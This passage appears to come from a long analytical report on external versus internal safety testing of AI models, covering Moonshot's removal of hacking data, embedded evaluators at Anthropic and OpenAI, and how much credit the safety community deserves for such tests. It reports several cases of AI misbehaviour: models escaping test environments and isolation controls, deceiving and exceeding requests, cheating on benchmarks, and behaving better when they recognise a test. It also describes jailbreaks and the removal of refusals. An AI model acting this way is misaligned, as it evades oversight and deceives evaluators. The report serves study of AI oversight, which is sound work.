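| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 57 | No result |

On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3 without the hacking data and would have scored 57 points higher with it. Removing the data therefore canceled only about a sixth of the increase. This may understate the effect, because scores near the top of a test have less room to move. Measured in odds, as on CAISI's scale, the removal canceled about a quarter of the increase.

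The three attempts make the scores look higher than a single try would. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of solving a task would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)^3,

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Moonshot's scores would then correspond to a p of about 13% for K3, 54% for the version with the hacking data and 43% for K3.1 Pro. An attacker using K3.1 Pro would need about 2.4 attempts per success instead of 1.8, which is a small inconvenience for someone who can keep trying.

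Artificial Analysis' scores also show a large rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The scores came out within two days of the launch, so K3.1 Pro did have an early outside test of hacking ability. But they can't be used to confirm the reduction, because Artificial Analysis had no results for the version with the hacking data.

Under its policy, Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). That frontier includes closed models. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

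The policy lets Moonshot release a more dangerous open model each time the best closed models improve. It would probably have allowed GLM-5.3 too, since CAISI put that model about four months behind the leading US systems. The policy also doesn't stop Moonshot from releasing the best hacking model that anyone can download. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test but above a version of that DeepSeek model on Artificial Analysis' index.

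Moonshot has not published its exploit test, so outsiders can't rerun it. The scores are also hard to relate to other tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but achieved arbitrary code execution in none of 41 tasks in the UK AISI and CAISI assessment. Moonshot's tasks are evidently easier, perhaps because of the hints, so K3.1 Pro's score of 81% doesn't mean it would take over Chrome's JavaScript engine four times out of five.

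More importantly, Moonshot is not known to have reported what happens when someone trains K3.1 Pro further. Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because it may leave less ability to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data from the start. The model resisted attempts to teach it that material for up to 10,000 training steps.

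Moonshot's method is weaker because it started from K3, which had already learned whatever its original training data contained about hacking. GLM-5.3's large gain over GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, shows that later training can add a lot. Few criminals could train at Z.ai's scale, but recovering the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed might take much less training.

### What caused Moonshot's change

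The July assessment of K3 came three months before the launch, probably early enough to have influenced the training. Moonshot reduced the model's ability but did not fix the weak safeguards that the testers had found. In November, FAR.AI could still get K3.1 Pro to comply with almost every harmful request. The assessment may nonetheless have prompted Moonshot's change, because a developer that knows anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model might sensibly try to reduce the ability instead.

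Some other possible causes came too late. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only about a week before the launch, according to AsiaOne. By then Moonshot must have nearly finished training both versions, so the proposal could have influenced them only if the company had heard about it in advance. Anthropic criticized GLM-5.3 on September 29, less than four weeks before the launch, which also seems short notice for a training change on this scale.

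Moonshot also had commercial and political reasons to appear careful. In July, a White House adviser accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable and having access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Moonshot was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, after a private funding round valued it at about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). American sanctions could reduce that value. Removing hacking data would weaken one argument for restricting Chinese models, though it would not address the accusations about chips and copying.

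Moonshot also gave up little by making the change. By the company's own measurements, K3.1 Pro was within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a major coding test, so it was still useful to customers who wanted it for programming. Moonshot could gain a reputation for caution while releasing a model far better at hacking than its last one.

In press accounts of the launch, Moonshot does not cite any outside test as its reason for removing hacking ability from the model. The government assessment, criticism of other open models and the planned share sale all gave it reasons to act, and there isn't enough public evidence to separate their effects. Outside testers probably helped convince Moonshot that hacking was the risk it had to address, but there is little evidence that they determined how much of the ability it removed.

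## Whether outside testing can replace internal testing

Developers use internal testing to measure what a model can do before release and what it can do without safeguards, and to watch how it behaves during training and when their own staff use it. They also use it to find the causes of a result, drawing on their knowledge of the training data, and to decide whether to stop or change the release.

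Outsiders with a model's weights and enough money and skill can measure what it can do without safeguards about as well as the developer can. They can do little of the other testing that developers do internally unless the developer gives them access, and even then they can't stop a release.

| Job | Open weights | Public interface | Arranged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure ability before release | No | No | Yes |
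| Measure ability without safeguards | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the developer supplies such a version |
| Watch training and internal use | No | No | Partly |
| Use knowledge of the training data | Only by indirect tests | Only by indirect tests | Yes, if the developer shares it |
| Stop or change a release | No | No | Only by persuading the developer |

### Measuring ability

Outsiders who rely on downloaded weights have to wait for their release, though UK AISI and CAISI could start sooner on Kimi K3 because Moonshot offered it as a service first. Testers who arrange access with the developer can start before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and some of its own results. Apollo Research later compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release versions of the model. But the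 developer has to agree to such access, and the five companies that METR lists as past partners in risk assessments are all American.

Users of a public interface can't switch off a model's filters or its trained refusals, so SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7. OpenAI let cyber and biology testers run its models with and without safeguards. It also gave a panel of experts a version trained to answer any request. The experts tried their own biological scenarios on it and judged how much the answers would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice.

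Outside testers can modify an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but they don't always do so. Anthropic's staff removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, while CAISI left GLM-5.2's in place.

Testers can find out what a model can already do by removing its refusals, but it is harder to find out what a criminal could train it to do. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model further to see whether someone could make it dangerously capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI asked outsiders to review this experiment rather than repeat it, because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. The reviewers saw records of the runs over several weeks. OpenAI changed its training method in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

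OpenAI's argument is reasonable for training on that scale, but it meant that the company with the most to gain from a reassuring result ran the most important experiment. If the developer doesn't run such an experiment, though, it may not be run. Moonshot has not reported a comparable one for K3.1 Pro, and few outside testers could afford to do it properly.

### Training, internal use and data

Released weights contain no record of how a model behaved during training or what the company's staff allowed it to do. OpenAI's worst known incident happened during internal hacking tests in 2026, when its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack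 Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

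Z.ai and Moonshot also saw their models' hacking ability grow during training, when the companies could still act on it. Outsiders learned about this growth only when the companies told them.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Outsiders could review this documentation, but someone inside the company has to collect the evidence for it.

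Access to the training data let Moonshot find and remove some of the material behind its model's hacking ability. Without the data, testers have to infer what a model has seen from its answers, as METR did with its paraphrased science questions. Japan's AI Safety Institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.3 had remembered its exploits. Z.ai could search its training data for those exploits, though even a match wouldn't prove that the model had relied on them.

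### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNA in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and the other of how it reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond a request without checking back.

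An outsider with access to both models could have run similar evaluations. But OpenAI had its results before the launch, and the people who received them could cancel it. UK AISI and CAISI also had results on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but they could only publish them, not cancel the release.

The chance that testing keeps a dangerous model from being released is roughly

P(stopped) = d × a,

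where d is the chance that the testers find the problem in time and a is the chance that the developer then holds the model back. Suppose an outside group would find 90% of serious problems in time, but developers would act on only one finding in ten. It would stop 9% of dangerous releases. A weaker internal team that found half the problems and got its way 60% of the time would stop 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better test can still be less useful.

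Developers can also use a test to set conditions for a release. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's risk framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had published no such framework by June 2026, so the public can't tell what result would make them hold a model back.

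The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but weak evidence that it usually does when it should. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders hear about the models a company cancels but can't easily count the ones it should have canceled and didn't.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outsiders examine some of this internal work. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed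 to see what Anthropic can't publish and report their conclusions.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four groups for similar but narrower work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and company | Team and duration | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | How much AI speeds up the company's research, and the resulting risks | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
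| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing published on internal-only models |
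| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work at Anthropic has produced findings that nobody could have reached from model weights alone. On November 5, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the company's August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

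Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to explain which important evidence was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

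OpenAI will let METR sample versions of a model from different points in its training, the model's attempts at tasks, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. This comes close to watching a training run, although METR will be examining records of the run that OpenAI selected.

Apollo plans to test four of OpenAI's claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. When a test checks a specific claim, the company can't easily present it as general approval. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms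 the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

That is better than the terms in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025. Under those terms, evaluators needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, and even the terms of the agreement were confidential.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The new arrangements still fall short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, about which the public has no other source of information, but it can't publish those results. It will send its full findings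 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### How much access is enough

Researchers who want more outside testing disagree more about which kind of access to ask for than about whether access matters. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed treating flaws in AI models more like security bugs in software. Outsiders would file standardized reports, companies would promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. This approach suits a developer that has not invited outside testers. Someone testing Grok through its public service could lose their account, which is not a risk when testing GLM-5.3 on a private server.

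Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors need much deeper access, because much of the safety evidence is legitimately confidential. They proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On this view, an outside tester can learn almost nothing about a company from a benchmark score for a model downloaded from it.

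Deep access can also make evaluators dependent on the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

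Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since nobody is known to have given it the power to block a model. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to settle. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, most recently over the early warning threshold, and it disclosed the redactions prominently. But it agreed with the company on the larger question of whether the risk was low, and outsiders can't rerun the assessment to see whether people without those ties would also have agreed.

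Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that programs placing outside evaluators inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the companies ignore their findings. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not known to have taken even the first step of inviting an American or British evaluator to work inside their companies.

### Models that recognize tests

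By June 2026, Chinese models could also recognize when they were being tested, as Muse Spark had in Apollo's tests. Neo Research, a Singapore lab, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in fictional scenarios, developed by Anthropic, that threaten the model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never recognizing the test to recognizing it nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognized the test nearly 80% of the time. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

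If models behave better when they recognize a test, a trend in test results can mislead. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes and misbehaves in 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 5% of tests, the tester sees misbehavior in 19% of all tests. If a later version recognizes 70%, the tester sees misbehavior in 6%. The developer could report that misbehavior had fallen by about two thirds, although the model would be just as likely to misbehave when it thought it was not being tested.

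A model may recognize a test and behave differently, whether the developer or an outsider runs it. The developer has an extra source of evidence, because it can compare test results with records of real use by its staff and customers. OpenAI let some outside testers read models' raw reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning too. They can also examine its internal activity and try to suppress its recognition of the test, which a customer of a closed service can't do. An outsider with open weights may therefore be better placed to deal with this problem than one with a short agreement and limited access.

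### What outsiders do better

Outside testers can compare models from different developers more fairly than the developers can. A developer usually knows the best settings for its own model and has less reason to find the best ones for a competitor's. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the same agent software and token budgets for all the models it ran. A developer may also be unable to get a competitor's model without its filters. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their filters off, but Z.ai could have bought access only to the filtered versions.

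An outside tester can also use questions the developer has never seen. GLM-5.2 and V4 looked much weaker on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, than on the benchmarks their developers chose. A developer can write private tests too, but the people who train the model may know roughly what is in them and can keep training until the score improves, so the tests become less informative the more the developer uses them.

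CAISI ran the weights itself, so it could keep Z.ai from seeing the questions in HijackEval, its private test of agent hijacking. Testers who use a developer's servers have to trust the developer's promise to keep no records. OpenAI has made this promise to some testers.

The greatest advantage of outside testing is that the evaluator can publish a result the company dislikes. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's approval to call V4 eight months behind. Evaluators who sign an agreement with the developer give up some of this freedom in exchange for better evidence, and goodwill can't fully remove this trade-off. It would probably be best to have one group test inside the company and another, with no obligations to the developer, test the released model.

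### Does free testing discourage internal testing?

Even when outside testing can't replace internal testing, it may affect how much testing a developer does itself. If CAISI will measure a model's hacking ability for free, Z.ai may decide not to measure it. Or Z.ai may test more carefully, so that it finds problems before they appear in a US government report.

In a simple model of the choice, a developer runs its own tests if

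(1 − q × s) × B + q × E > C,

where C is the cost of the tests and B is what the results would be worth to the developer if nobody else tested the model. The chance that outsiders test it is q, and s is the share of B that their results would supply for free. E is the embarrassment that the developer avoids by finding a problem first. A higher chance of outside testing encourages internal testing if E is greater than s × B, and discourages it if E is smaller.

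The share s is small when outside results arrive after the release, too late to inform it. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 31 days after release, so it could hardly have replaced a pre-release test. Faster outside testing would give the public better warning but could tempt developers to rely on it more. Transluce's work at OpenAI should create less of this temptation, since Transluce is reviewing internal tests and would have little to review if OpenAI stopped running them.

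Saving money is a poor reason to skip the simpler tests. Z.ai could easily afford the model fees for Japan's run of ExploitBench, though staff and expertise cost more. A company may also avoid testing because it doesn't want a written record of a danger it plans to ignore. Outside tests would weaken that motive by creating the record anyway.

The developers' publications fit slightly better with the idea that outside testing encourages internal testing, since Z.ai and Moonshot both reported more hacking results after the government tests of July 2026. But Z.ai had published one cyber score before CAISI tested any of its models, and DeepSeek published no dangerous-capability results for V4 after more than a year of outside tests.

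Published results are an imperfect guide to internal testing, as Z.ai's unpublished evaluations of GLM-5 show. Outside testing could lead a company to test more but publish less, or to publish tests it had always run. Dated internal records would show which had happened, particularly if they included when staff planned each test and whether anyone cited an outside report as a reason to add or drop it. Staff numbers and testing budgets would also help.

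Without such records, researchers could compare how much developers test their own models for hacking and for skill with biological weapons. Outsiders have tested Chinese models heavily for hacking but hardly at all for biological weapons skill. As outside coverage grows, developers would do less of their own testing on hacking than on biology if free testing discourages internal work, and more if embarrassment encourages it. The comparison would need to account for how quickly models have improved at hacking, which would lead a careful developer to test it more even if CAISI didn't exist.

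A government tester could run a cleaner experiment by randomly choosing which of several similar models to examine, announcing the choice before the models are released, and comparing what the developers did next. There are only a handful of leading Chinese developers, so the experiment would take years to produce a clear answer.

If CAISI has really stopped publishing its research, it may have accidentally begun a rough experiment on whether fear of being embarrassed by outside tests drives internal testing. If it does, Chinese developers should gradually report fewer internal tests while CAISI publishes nothing. Moonshot's October results for K3.1 Pro came too early to tell, because the company must have planned those tests when it still had good reason to expect a CAISI report.

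## Who deserves credit for outside testing

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not ask METR or CAISI to test their models, so they deserve little credit for the tests. The AI safety community deserves more, because its members founded METR and helped build the British and American governments' testing institutes. But governments also had their own reasons to test Chinese models, and might have done so even if nobody had worried about an AI catastrophe.

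Counterfactual influence puts a number on the difference the community made. For any given test,

counterfactual influence = P(test happens with the community) − P(test happens without it).

The AI safety community's credit for a test is zero if the test would have been just as likely without the community, and close to one if the test depended entirely on it. The credit can also be negative, for example if a government avoids testing because it dislikes the people who recommend it.

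How much credit the AI safety community deserves depends heavily on which of its activities we imagine removing. People worried about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without them, today's language models might have arrived later or looked quite different, and nobody can say which tests would have followed. It is easier to assess a scenario in which the AI industry is the same but, from 2022 onward, nobody in the community ran, funded or argued for tests of dangerous capabilities.

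### METR, Apollo and the British institute

METR began as a testing group inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align future AI with human interests. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, founded ARC, and Beth Barnes started the testing group, called ARC Evals, in 2022. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, Barnes had previously worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and at OpenAI, where the work included checking code models for misalignment before release. ARC described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. That December, the group became a separate nonprofit named METR. It published its first DeepSeek test 14 months later.

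METR's money comes from donors. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

METR would not exist without the AI safety community, so the community deserves almost all the credit for METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen. It probably also deserves most of the credit for any autonomy testing of these models outside China. METR has not covered the leading Chinese models of 2026, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published an autonomy test of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory does test for self-replication, but with a framework that the safety consultancy Concordia AI helped write.

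Apollo Research has similar roots. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded it in 2023 to detect deception by AI systems. Its first host was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement. Safety researchers had described scheming in theory before anyone could test a model for it. A security firm or standards agency would have had little reason to look for scheming in Meta's Muse Spark.

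UK AISI has more mixed origins. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth. When Hogarth arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Eleven weeks later, the team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organizations (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). ARC Evals, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety also became partners of the taskforce.

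National security officials were also involved from the beginning, holding three of the seven seats on the taskforce's first advisory board, including one held by the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns about AI risk, held two more. The taskforce's partners included the security firm Trail of Bits, and techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* also lists the AI companies Faculty and Advai and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

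Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by the end of October 2023, the taskforce had tripled its research team and had 11 partners, who worked on subjects including deceptive behavior. Apollo was one of the partners. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had become chief technology officer.

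Britain would probably have tested models for hacking eventually, because GCHQ needs to know what attackers can do. But a department with one relevant researcher could not have done it quickly. Many of the people who made an early start possible came from the safety community, and without them the institute would probably have paid less attention to autonomy and deception.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

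CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST. In April 2024 the government named five people, including Christiano as head of AI safety, to join the institute's director and chief technology officer. The other leaders came from places such as NIST, the White House, Stanford and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. So Christiano was the only one of the seven with a career in AI alignment, but he was chosen to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

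In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute published no test of a Chinese model before it was renamed.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned it to assess adversaries' AI systems, their adoption abroad and any backdoors in them, in cooperation with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The assignment came seven weeks before the AI Action Plan specifically directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but did not list loss of control.

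The administration that decided to test DeepSeek had just removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, and all of CAISI's public assessments of Chinese models came after that change. But the institute already had testers, software and agreements with American developers, which the AI safety community had helped put in place.

The change of government may not have been decisive either. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump took office, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new president's priorities from the effect of a surprisingly strong Chinese model. A Democratic administration might have ordered the same tests and presented them differently.

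### Origins outside the safety community

NIST was comparing other people's software long before anyone there worked on catastrophic AI risk. It has run public evaluations of text search since 1992 and of commercial face recognition since 2000. Chinese companies' algorithms were among the best performers in its face-recognition evaluations in the late 2010s, so the agency already had experience ranking Chinese AI products. But unlike DeepSeek in CAISI's evaluation, the developers in those earlier evaluations chose to take part.

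University researchers and hacking contests supplied much of the test material. Cybench, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek's models, consists of tasks from past capture-the-flag contests, as CAISI explains in its November 2025 account of cheating by AI agents. In these contests, competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret piece of text. The table shows where other parts of CAISI's 2026 tests came from.

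| Part of CAISI's tests | Origin |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | CAISI, using challenges from Arizona State University's training platform |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | OpenAI |
| FrontierScience (science) | OpenAI |
| GPQA (science) | Researchers at New York University |
| SMT and PUMaC (mathematics) | CAISI, using student contests at Stanford and Princeton |
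| Item response theory | Human exams |
| Inspect (software for running tests) | UK AISI |

The table understates the safety community's part. Apart from CAISI's own benchmarks, Inspect is the only item from an institute the community helped build, but a benchmark from a university can also owe something to the community. GPQA's questions are meant to be hard enough for research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a standard problem in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, started a program in 2023 to pay for tests of AI agents and gave some of the money to universities.

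Security firms had a commercial reason to test DeepSeek. Cisco, which sells security products, published its jailbreak test of R1 within two weeks of the model's release, eight months before CAISI's report. Cisco took its 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, which the Center for AI Safety helped create, but it could have used another set, so this doesn't mean the center caused the test.

Intelligence agencies had also examined AI models for their own purposes. The National Security Agency had reviewed Grok and other language models by November 2024. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began a program on hidden backdoors in AI around 2019, and NIST ran the program's tests. The instruction for CAISI to look for backdoors continues that work.

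Even the intelligence agencies had some ties to the safety community. Jason Matheny directed IARPA before founding a Georgetown University research center with money from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleges that Matheny, as a White House adviser, hired people who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The article describes him and these staff as having ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before the US AI Safety Institute existed, so these hires are at most an indirect cause of CAISI's tests.

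Rivalry with China gave American officials the clearest reason to test Chinese models in particular. Members of Congress asked for comparisons with American models in May 2025, and Congress later paid for them. Many people in the safety community wanted governments to test models from every country, but they had no special reason to ask about Communist Party talking points or the price of DeepSeek's tokens. CAISI's first report covered both subjects but left out autonomy and deception, which suggests that rivalry influenced it more than the safety community did.

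### Mistaking an outside test for a developer's own practice

The number of developers whose models have been safety tested doesn't measure how many developers have adopted testing, because someone else may have run the tests. For example, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes CAISI's testing and isn't evidence that Z.ai tested anything.

Four leading Chinese models of 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) have each had a government test of their hacking ability published, but only GLM-5.3 came with a hacking score from its developer. Crediting developers with the government tests would suggest that they had published hacking results for all four models instead of one.

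Even that one score is weak evidence of influence, since Z.ai was also advertising the model to security companies. But the other developers may have tested in private, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that there was no influence.

### Mistaking a weakly tied developer for an untouched one

It is also a mistake to measure the community's influence by comparing Anthropic and OpenAI with DeepSeek and Z.ai, as if it had influenced only the first two. METR has tested DeepSeek's models and UK AISI has tested Z.ai's, so the community has affected what the public knows about both groups, even if DeepSeek's staff have had no contact with safety researchers.

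As an invented example, suppose that outsiders test 90% of the leading models from developers with close ties to the AI safety community and 70% of those from developers with weak ties. Comparing the two groups would credit the community with the 20-percentage-point difference. But if outsiders would have tested only 40% of the models in each group without the community, then the community raised the rate by 50 points for the first group and 30 points for the second. The comparison leaves out the 30-point increase that both groups share.

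Statisticians call this kind of effect a spillover, because a treatment given to one group also reaches the comparison group. The spillover makes the community look less influential than it was. If the outcome is the developer's own behavior, counting outside tests makes the community look more influential than it was, because a METR report on DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek changed anything.

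### A worked example

The following probabilities are also invented. They concern two government tests, one of how well DeepSeek's models can hack and one of whether a Chinese model refuses dangerous biology requests.

| Test | Chance with the community | Chance without it | Counterfactual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Biology safeguards | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

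The hacking test is more likely than the biology test in both cases because security agencies and politicians worried about China would want it anyway. The community therefore has more influence on the biology test.

Since both kinds of test did happen, it may be more useful to ask how likely it is that a published test needed the community. If the community never prevented a test that would otherwise have taken place, the answer is

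share needing the community = (chance with − chance without) / chance with.

This gives 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%, for the hacking test and 0.40 / 0.60, or about 67%, for the biology test.

The chance that a test would happen without the AI safety community is the hardest to estimate. One way is to multiply the chance that the government would want the test by the chance that it would have a team able to run it. This could give 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70 for hacking and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for biology.

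If the chance of having a capable team without the community were 0.40 instead of 0.80, and nothing else changed, the chance of a hacking test without the community would fall to 0.35 and that of a biology test to 0.10. The community's influence would rise to 0.60 for hacking and 0.50 for biology, so hacking would become the test it influenced more. The share of published tests that needed the community would rise to 63% for hacking and 83% for biology.

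The evidence for that assumption is mixed. The British department had a single frontier AI researcher in 2023, which suggests that governments were short of suitable people. But NIST had decades of experience in evaluating software, and the NSA had reviewed several language models by late 2024. The higher figure fits the view that NIST could have borrowed hackers from the NSA, while the lower one fits the view that running AI agents through long tasks was a rare skill, which METR and a few companies had developed.

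The example also leaves out timing. Even if a test would have happened without a community's help, the community could still have made it happen sooner. For an open-weight model, testing a few weeks earlier can mean the results come out before the weights are released rather than after.

### When several causes would each have been enough

Counterfactual influence produces odd results when an event has more causes than it needs. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, removing either fire would not have saved the house, so each gets a score of zero.

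Some outside tests may be like this. The hacking test can again show how the credit could be divided, this time with rivalry with China as a separate cause. The chance of 0.70 applies with the rivalry but without the community. Suppose the chance would be 0.60 with the community but no rivalry, and 0.10 with neither.

| | No rivalry | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| No community | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Community | 0.60 | 0.95 |

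Removing the community lowers the chance by 0.25, and removing the rivalry lowers it by 0.35. These add up to 0.60, but the two causes together raise the chance by 0.85, from 0.10 to 0.95. The remaining 0.25 comes from cases in which either cause alone would have been enough.

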